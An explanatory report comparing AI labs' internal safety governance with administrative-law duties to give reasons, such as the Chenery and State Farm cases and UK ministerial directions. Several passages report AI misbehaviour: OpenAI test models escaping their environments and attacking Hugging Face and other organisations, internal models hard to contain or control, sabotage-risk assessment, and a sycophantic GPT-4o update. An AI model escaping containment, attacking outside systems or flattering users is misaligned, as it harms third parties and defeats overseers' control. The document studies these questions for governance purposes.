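# Should AI labs have to publish reasons when they overrule internal safety objections?

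## What happens now when an AI lab overrules a safety objection?

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ people to find out what a new model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, and to report to the company's leaders before deployment. Occasionally they conclude that the company should wait or change its plan, and the leaders go ahead anyway. The public usually learns of such a disagreement, if at all, from a leak or from the company's own account after something has gone wrong.

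A stricter rule requires US government agencies to give reasons for important decisions, and a court can send a decision back if the agency failed to address a serious objection. A similar rule for AI labs would require them to publish their reasons when they overrule their own safety staff. How much this would add depends on what the labs already do, and their procedures change quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its rules between February and July 2026.

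### Decisions, objections and overruling

In a deployment decision, a company chooses whether to put a model into use, when, for whom and with which safeguards. It can deploy the model externally, to customers and the public, or internally, for use by its own staff and automated systems in tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Internal deployment attracts less notice, but a model that helps to build its successor could do damage without reaching a customer. To inform the decision, technical staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and safety specialists write an assessment based on the results. A senior executive, usually the CEO or someone the CEO has named, makes the decision, which board members may review before or after it is made.

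Objections enter this process in different forms. A safety body, meaning a standing committee with a defined role in the procedure, can formally recommend against deployment. A reviewer whom the company has asked to check a draft assessment can write a dissent from its conclusions. Any employee can send a warning, even unasked, by email or through a reporting line. All of these count as internal safety objections if they are recorded, but some are easier to lose than others. A formal recommendation goes to someone who is supposed to act on it. A written dissent survives if the company keeps reviewers' comments with the final text. An employee's warning may leave no record except the email itself.

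A lab overrules an objection when it goes ahead without meeting the condition the objection set. Suppose a safety committee recommends holding a model back until engineers have switched on a system that monitors the model's actions. If the lab's leaders launch on schedule and promise to add the monitoring next month, they have overruled the objection, even if they listened carefully and had good reasons. They would have accepted it by delaying the launch until the monitoring was on.

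An objection is overruled when someone with authority knows about it and decides to go ahead anyway. Leaving an objection unanswered is a different failure, because the model ships without anyone having decided whether the objection should stop it. An executive who overruled a colleague had reasons, good or bad, that could be published, while one who never replied may have had none. A duty to publish reasons only for explicit refusals would therefore reward leaders for not replying.

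### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on public risk reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models and explain why it is going ahead. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of product launches. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model significantly raises those risks.

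Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The report and all this feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Once they have approved the report, they send it with their decision and the internal feedback to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

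A reviewer's dissent thus reaches people who outrank the executives who may have rejected it, but after the decision has been made. The Board and the Trust have to approve a report in advance only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the argument, meaning that Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway.

The public version of the report must say whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. If the company relies on marginal risk and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. For certain internal deployments since the last report, Anthropic must discuss how it decided to deploy and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The company may redact the report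 to obey the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists.

Anthropic has already promised to publish its reasons, but not the objections. The policy does not require the company to include or summarise staff feedback in the public report, reveal how many reviewers disagreed, or answer them. An outside reader gets the case for going ahead but cannot tell whether anyone inside the company raised the best argument against it.

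That explanation has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. An objector could often point to a missing safeguard that the earlier versions required, but more disagreements are now likely to be about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, a judgement outsiders can check only by reading the reasons.

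Other parts of the policy partly fill this gap. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic must also commission an outside review, with public comments, when redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions of a report on a model that can automate AI research. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review. Outside reviewers are free to publish their disagreements, as the evaluation group METR did in October 2026, but employees have no equivalent route for publishing the same criticism.

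Staff can also report breaches of the policy, including anonymously. Anthropic investigates, updates the Board every quarter, and may give public notice if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. But an employee who believes the CEO followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has no breach to report. The yearly third-party check on the policy likewise covers only procedure, not the substance of decisions.

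### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's equivalent rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025). The framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

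OpenAI staff first test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper research. If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment or request more evidence. It can also find the safeguards insufficient, which is a formal safety objection, and propose different conditions.

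The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's framework contains no special procedure for rejecting the group's advice, so the CEO need not refer the matter to the board or write a reply.

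OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, it also promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other context that was decisive, subject to redaction. This is a fairly broad promise to give reasons, but leadership can keep it without answering the group's arguments or even mentioning that the group advised otherwise.

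The framework is stricter when OpenAI's reason is a competitor's conduct. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge this and share information to support the claim that its protections remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic also sets itself stricter requirements when it relies on what competitors are doing. Neither company has a similar rule for going ahead against the advice of its own staff.

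In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This record is useful because later readers can check the decision against it. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification, but leadership could consider them and still reject them. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

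OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the announcement on 18 August. OpenAI decided on the rewrite because it had found that Astra, its forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, while the rewrite was still under way.

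Later announcements suggest more checks before a model advances. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. By 18 November, OpenAI required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

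A safety case would help objectors by letting them challenge a particular step in the argument, but it would not change who decides. OpenAI has not announced that it will take the final decision away from leadership or publish dissent, so the April 2025 rules on both points appear to stand. It is less certain who will write the objections. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

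### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large US labs have published less about how they handle disagreement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and internal governance bodies judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior executives after a review by several teams. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies mainly on benchmark scores and individual "risk owners", and mentions that employees are free to take urgent concerns to government agencies. None of these versions commits the company to publishing an internal safety objection or a reply to one.

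### The recorded cases

The fullest account of a lab setting aside its own testers' doubts is OpenAI's, about an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them, praising poor ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it explained the decision to launch in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

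This was a weak objection. By OpenAI's account, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and they do not appear to have asked for a delay. The public has only the company's version of what they said. Flattery is also not among the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so the Safety Advisory Group had no obvious role. Still, OpenAI explained frankly why it preferred its metrics to its testers' judgement, and it promised to block future launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. It published the explanation and the promise after withdrawing the product, when the failure was already public knowledge.

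On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported a more serious case. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the story, which Business Standard ran in India as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed. Later, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

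The executives overruled the warning, though the headline uses the word "ignored". They knew about the warning, cited the schedule in their reply, and went ahead. Their reply did not address the employees' concern about whether the monitoring was good enough. If a rule had required the executives to publish their reply, they might have ordered the monitoring, or they might have found a better-sounding reason.

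Less is known about OpenAI's side. Business Standard printed no comment from the company on the emails. The closest thing to a reply came six weeks earlier, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Both accounts could be true, because the company may have underestimated the model by discounting a warning. The newspaper story also doesn't establish that the emails were about that model, or that the employees' proposals would have stopped it. OpenAI has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. According to Constantin, this takes roughly 20% more computing, which gives some idea of what granting such a request can require of a lab.

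The most recent case involves many more people, and the models have not been released. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had proved hard to contain or control even in internal tests, though some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model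 internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Neither company has decided to release the models, so neither has overruled an objection to releasing them. The sources are anonymous, and the two dozen people familiar with the debate may not all have objected. Employees who want training or internal use to stop, however, are objecting to something the company is already doing. A duty to give reasons that began only at public release would not cover their objections.

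Anthropic has shown that a lab can publish internal criticism. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model it had released that May. The report judged the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low, but not completely negligible. Anthropic also released a review by METR and a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. The internal reviewers found weaknesses in the reasoning but broadly accepted the conclusion, so Anthropic did not have to publish an objection it had overruled, which would have been harder. Under the policy it adopted nine months later, reviewers' comments go to the CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust, but the company may leave them out of the public report.

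## What must government agencies explain, and does the comparison with AI labs hold?

US federal agencies owe their reasons mainly to courts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, judges must set aside any agency action they find "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act itself requires little written explanation. An agency that issues a rule after public comment must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, which could fit on a page.

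Judges developed the rest of the duty because they need enough explanation to tell whether a decision is arbitrary. As Ascher and Lewis explain in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, agencies now have to examine the relevant data, respond to significant public comments and defend the assumptions behind any mathematical model they use. Lawyers call the courts' review of this reasoning hard-look review. If the explanation falls short, the court usually remands the decision, sending it back for the agency to explain properly or make again.

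### Why later reasons do not count

An agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. The rule comes from the Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares on the market. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. They had to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for trustees.

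The Court read the precedents differently, finding that judges had never barred managers from trading in their company's shares merely because they were managers. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a stricter rule, since managers control the timing and the terms. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the Commission could act on such grounds. But the Commission had not based its order on them, and a court that upheld the order on those grounds would be making a policy judgement that Congress had left to the Commission.

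On remand the Commission again ruled against the managers, this time with a better explanation based on its own experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947, in the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* Justice Frank Murphy wrote the opinion, although he had joined the dissent four years earlier. In that dissent, Justice Hugo Black had complained that the Court was only making the Commission "use more words". He warned that demands for detailed findings could trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae", an early version of the complaint that court review slows agencies down.

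Under the same rule, a lab would have to defend a release with what its leaders wrote beforehand. OpenAI's account of launching the GPT-4o update would not have counted, because the company wrote it after withdrawing the update.

### The airbag case

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, devices that protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seat belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. The department's car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA rescinded the requirement before it took effect.

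NHTSA gave a serious reason. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them that way, so the agency could no longer predict that the rule would make many more people wear belts. Complying with the rule would cost about $1 billion.

Insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White set out the test that courts still use. An agency normally acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of opinion or to expertise. Judges may not overturn a decision just because they prefer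 another policy.

NHTSA had missed an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts were the trouble, it could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective. White found that "not one sentence" of its statement discussed this option. In court, the defenders of the rescission offered reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, including difficulties with small cars and a possible public backlash. The Court, applying *Chenery*, refused to consider these reasons because the agency had never given them. White added that agencies need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the existing standard already allowed them.

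All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to explain why it abandoned airbags and why it did not require automatic belts that owners could not detach. They split five to four over whether its explanation about detachable belts was adequate. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt that someone reattaches once will keep protecting people until it is detached again. The dissenters found the explanation imperfect but adequate.

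The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering it to require airbags, and the department studied the whole subject again. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, which defended the outcome in a later case, the new rule of July 1984 restored the passive-restraint requirement in essentially its old form. Carmakers had to comply in 10% of their cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws first.

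This time the department also considered and rejected an airbags-only rule. It estimated that an airbag would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace. It also cited weak protection in some kinds of crash, public fears that the bags would go off by accident, and the danger of discouraging better inventions. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the department issued instead in 1986.

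Congress went further in 1991. The U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use* required front airbags in every new passenger car made after August 1997. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimated that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people aged 13 and over in 2017. Congress deserves much of the credit, and carmakers might have adopted airbags anyway. But the remand made the department compare the options before it could drop its requirement, and after doing so the department kept it.

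If the published account is accurate, the OpenAI executives who answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule would have failed White's test because they did not address the warning itself. They could have made the same decision and passed by explaining why the extra monitoring was not worth the computing power it would use.

### How strict the test is now

The Supreme Court has sometimes required more from agencies than a plausible explanation. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but internal documents showed that his own department had gone to great lengths to obtain the Justice Department's request. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found that the only stated reason appeared to be a pretext. "Accepting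 contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*.

The ABA Journal quoted Roberts as saying that the Court did not hold the decision "substantively invalid", so Ross could in principle have tried again to add the question with an honest reason. But the deadline for printing the forms was days away, and the government printed them without the question, as the Constitutional Accountability Center recounts. Roberts also accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. The judges discovered the pretext, which could not be detected from Ross's announcement alone, because they had an unusually large collection of internal records. Roberts said such collections should be rare.

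*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned an objection that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not answered. EPA had proposed to reject 23 states' plans for controlling ozone pollution and replace them with a single federal plan. It chose pollution controls by finding the point at which more spending in upwind states would bring little further improvement downwind. Commenters warned that EPA would have to redo this analysis if some states dropped out. EPA instead added a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Courts then suspended its rejection of 12 state plans. While the case continued, five Supreme Court justices blocked the federal plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, because EPA had probably failed to explain its decision.

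Four justices dissented. *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's argument that no commenter had made quite this objection and that the majority had supplied the wording itself. She thought EPA's documents arguably showed that the number of states did not affect the agency's method. The majority had not found the plan unreasonable, yet upwind polluters could now keep polluting for years. A lab with a duty to answer objections could face the same dispute over what an objector had meant, unless it recorded the objection in the objector's own words.

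Morris's *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy* argues that such cases have made a deferential test much harder to pass. It also cites *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), in which the Court set aside the government's decision to end a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. The acting secretary had not considered keeping their protection from deportation while ending their other benefits, much as NHTSA had not addressed airbags.

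Other recent decisions are far more lenient. *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax its limits on how many broadcast stations and newspapers one company could own in a local market. The Commission had little evidence about how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. It acknowledged the gaps, noted that nobody had sent it better data, and predicted little harm. The Court upheld the decision unanimously, holding that an agency's action had to be "reasonable and reasonably explained" but that the agency did not have to commission its own studies.

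*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a law that makes agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah without fully examining the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the appeals court should have deferred to the board, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion summed up the principle for such cases in one word, "Deference". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* adds that a project need not stop while the agency corrects a defective study. The law firm Fredrikson expects disagreement about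 how much the ruling changed, since the justices themselves disagreed.

In most of these cases, the agency lost if it left out a serious point or hid its motive, and won if it admitted uncertainty and made a judgement. *Ohio v. EPA* fits this pattern less well, because four justices thought the agency's answer was already in the documents.

The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) that lenient review was already the norm in the Supreme Court, and should be. Agencies had won the overwhelming majority of arbitrariness challenges there since the early 1980s. Their main argument is about decisions made with too little time and information. An agency may be unable to tell whether another study is worth doing until it has done it, or may have to choose between two options when the evidence favours neither. A choice that looks arbitrary on its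 own can therefore be sensible, and a judge should accept a good reason for not investigating further.

Their count covers only the Supreme Court, which hears a small and unusual selection of cases, and it predates the census, immigration and ozone decisions. The argument about limited information is stronger, and it applies well to AI labs. Another month of testing might reveal a dangerous ability or nothing at all, and no one can know beforehand. A thin standard would let a company explain that it stopped testing because more tests were unlikely to change the decision. White's opinion in *State Farm* is similar in that it allowed an agency to act under uncertainty but generally required it to explain why it was not looking for more evidence first.

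European Union law has a broader duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, even legislation, to state their reasons. EU courts require enough reasoning for the people affected to understand a measure and for a judge to review it, but not a reply to every argument. In Canada, judges developed the general principles. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Baker* (1999) that fairness sometimes requires written reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), it held that a decision may be unreasonable if the decision-maker fails to meaningfully address a party's central arguments, and that reasons must reflect the stakes for the person affected. These duties bind public authorities, and neither system has a general rule that companies must explain their decisions to the public.

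### Where a lab resembles an agency

In the airbag dispute, a public agency, NHTSA, decided how much protection people in cars should have, and carmakers built cars to its rules. For the most capable AI models, US law largely leaves both jobs to the company. OpenAI's leadership, for example, decides whether to accept the remaining risk of severe harm. Most of the people who could suffer that harm are neither customers nor shareholders and cannot decline the risk. A lab making this choice is acting more like NHTSA than like a carmaker.

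Outsiders also know much less than the company does. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) uses administrative law to address a different question, when people should hand governance decisions to AI systems, but his description of agencies also fits labs. Both know more than the institutions overseeing them, and their aims can diverge from the public's. Courts deal with this by checking how an agency reached its decision. A judge who cannot assess an ozone model can still notice that the agency never answered a criticism of it. Similarly, a regulator who could not repeat a lab's hacking tests could see that the lab didn't answer the tester's main point in its published reasons. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says administrative law fits many AI problems poorly.

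Conflicts of interest are probably worse at an AI lab than at a government agency. Officials can grow too close to an industry they regulate, but federal law generally bars them from deciding matters in which they have a financial stake. Lab executives often own part of the company whose model they are approving, and the company may lose customers to a competitor if they delay it. A published explanation would let other people look for signs that these interests influenced the decision, although the conflict would remain.

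### Where the comparison breaks down

In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack notes that courts uphold statutes for reasons Congress never stated and affirm lower courts' judgments that rest on the wrong reasons. Under the *Chenery* rule, they hold only agencies to the explanation given at the time. Stack traces the difference to constitutional limits on delegation, which require an agency to show that it is using its delegated power for the purpose Congress set. If Stack is right, the rule does not automatically apply to a company, which has no delegated power. A legislature could still adopt a similar rule to stop companies from inventing justifications after an accident.

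Judges also look to the statute to decide which reasons count. Congress had directed NHTSA to set practicable standards that met the need for safety, and White reminded the agency that Congress had put safety first. No comparable law ranks safety against revenue for AI labs. If executives wrote that they launched on time to stay ahead of a competitor, a court could not call this an improper factor, because companies ordinarily act for such reasons.

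The labs' own policies could supply a standard, but a lab can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A legislature that wanted courts to judge the quality of a lab's reasons would therefore have to list the relevant factors itself. It would have less to define if it only wanted the lab to answer its own staff, because the objection would identify the issue to address.

Under the business judgment rule in company law, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue must overcome this presumption, for example by proving a conflict of interest or gross negligence. Otherwise the judge will not reconsider the decision, even if it turned out badly. Seeking profit for the company does not count as a conflict, since directors are supposed to do that.

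Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Those people cannot sue over the balance, because the law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake do so.

The business judgment rule encourages directors to take commercial risks, and shareholders who dislike the results can replace the directors or sell their shares. Someone outside the company who is harmed by a model can't do either. The rule also covers only what directors owe the company and its shareholders. It protected carmakers' directors too, but the government could still require carmakers to install airbags. The rule therefore helps show how a new duty would change current law, but it gives little reason to oppose that change.

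In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Delaware law may thus require directors to make sure that warnings can reach them, though it leaves them wide freedom in how they respond.

A more basic objection is that private firms owe the public safe conduct but not an account of their thinking. An agency owes people reasons partly because it can fine them and take away their licences, and they cannot opt out of its authority. The law usually controls dangerous businesses through safety standards and damages, and lets managers keep their deliberations private. If risk to strangers were enough to require published reasons, every airline and chemical plant would have to publish its internal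 arguments. On this view, a government that considers AI models dangerous should regulate the danger directly.

Legislatures have, however, required some private companies to explain their decisions. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons on request, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why their posts were removed. These explanations go to the person affected. Releasing an AI model may affect everyone, so publication is the nearest equivalent. A duty to give reasons makes most sense when other safeguards are weak, as they may be here. Damages are a poor safeguard against harms too large for the company to pay for, and regulators may not yet know enough to write good technical standards. The case for the duty would weaken if a competent regulator began approving models itself, because the regulator would then have to explain its decisions.

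Published reasons are also easier to trust when other laws help outsiders check them. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Arvind Salem's article in The Regulatory Review on agencies' own use of AI, lists safeguards on agency staff, including oaths of office, civil service and whistleblower protections, and the Freedom of Information Act. Labs have partial substitutes, such as Anthropic's anonymous reporting line. But no general records law lets a citizen request a company's emails, the kind of record that exposed the census pretext, so a lab could publish an invented reason with much less fear of discovery than an agency could.

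### Agencies can keep staff dissent private

Even agencies rarely have to reveal what their staff thought. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records but lets agencies withhold advice and drafts that came before a decision. This protection, the deliberative-process privilege, exists so that staff can speak candidly and the public does not mistake a preliminary view for official policy. It does not cover the agency's final explanation or records that are at least 25 years old.

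In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the privilege covered something close to an internal safety objection. In 2013, staff at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that a proposed EPA rule on cooling water for power plants and factories was likely to jeopardise protected species. Senior officials decided the drafts needed more work and did not formally send them to EPA. EPA later changed its proposal, and the wildlife agencies concluded in a final opinion that the revised rule would not jeopardise the species. An environmental group requested the drafts, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the agencies could withhold them.

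Challengers can sometimes overcome the privilege, as they did in the census case, where the courts allowed an unusually extensive search for evidence of bad faith. Some statutes also require agencies to explain why they reject particular experts' advice. But agencies have no general duty to disclose that their own staff disagreed. A law requiring AI labs to publish their internal objections would therefore hold them to a stricter standard than government agencies usually face.

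The difference may be justified, because agencies hear objections from outside. EPA published its ozone plan as a proposal that anyone could criticise, and it had to answer the significant criticisms before the rule became final. A lab may first reveal a model on the day it releases it, or use it internally for months without telling anyone, so its own staff may be the only people who know enough to object in time. An employee's objection at a lab therefore serves much the same purpose as a public comment. An agency has to answer the substance of a public comment but can keep its staff's private advice about that comment confidential. A similar rule for labs would require the company to answer the substance of the objection but let it withhold the original memo and its author's name.

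## Who already has to explain overriding their own experts?

A few public bodies and one large technology company must respond publicly when they reject the advice of particular experts. The British government's spending rule comes closest to a duty that would suit an AI lab. Under it, a senior insider objects, the person in charge can override the objection, and the public can usually read what both wrote.

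### British ministers who spend against advice

In each UK government department, one official, called the accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for the use of public money. This is usually the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The government's guidance *Public spending* (2021) lists four standards the accounting officer must apply. Spending must have legal authority (regularity), respect Parliament's expectations of good conduct (propriety), offer value for money, and be feasible.

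If a minister's plan seems to fail one of these standards, the official first tries to settle the matter privately. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written order to proceed, called a ministerial direction. The minister then becomes responsible for the decision, and the official carries it out. The official should publish the direction as soon as possible, unless secrecy serves a broader public interest. A copy goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The auditor informs the Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs can investigate further.

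Before the early 1990s the government did not have to publish ministerial directions. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the top official responsible for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he considered a poor use of aid money. Foreign Secretary Douglas Hurd ordered him to go ahead. The public learned of the exchange about two years later, after the National Audit Office investigated, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. Since 2011 directions have been public by default, according to the government's collection *Ministerial Directions*.

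Ministers seldom use the power. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, about three a year. The pandemic was an exception. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, counted 19 in 2020, 14 of them about Covid-19. There had been seven in 2018 and five in 2019, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). In June 2020 the government published six directions in which the business secretary overrode officials' doubts about support schemes for companies.

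Having to give written reasons did not stop ministers from acting in an emergency, and the procedure may even have helped them. Permanent secretaries in Northern Ireland, which has a similar system, told the Northern Ireland Audit Office that they could not have released critical funds without it. An official who could not vouch for a rushed scheme could still run it once a minister had accepted responsibility. Durrant says many such decisions were right. In 2008 the chancellor, Alistair Darling, directed Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. Durrant considers this the right political decision, even though the Treasury did not think it the best use of public money.

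Officials also have an incentive to object formally. Peter Riddell, then chief executive of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants a ministerial direction as protection when facing a parliamentary committee. A safety chief at an AI lab has no such incentive. If a release goes badly, a private memo may help show that the chief warned the company, but it does not formally transfer responsibility to the CEO.

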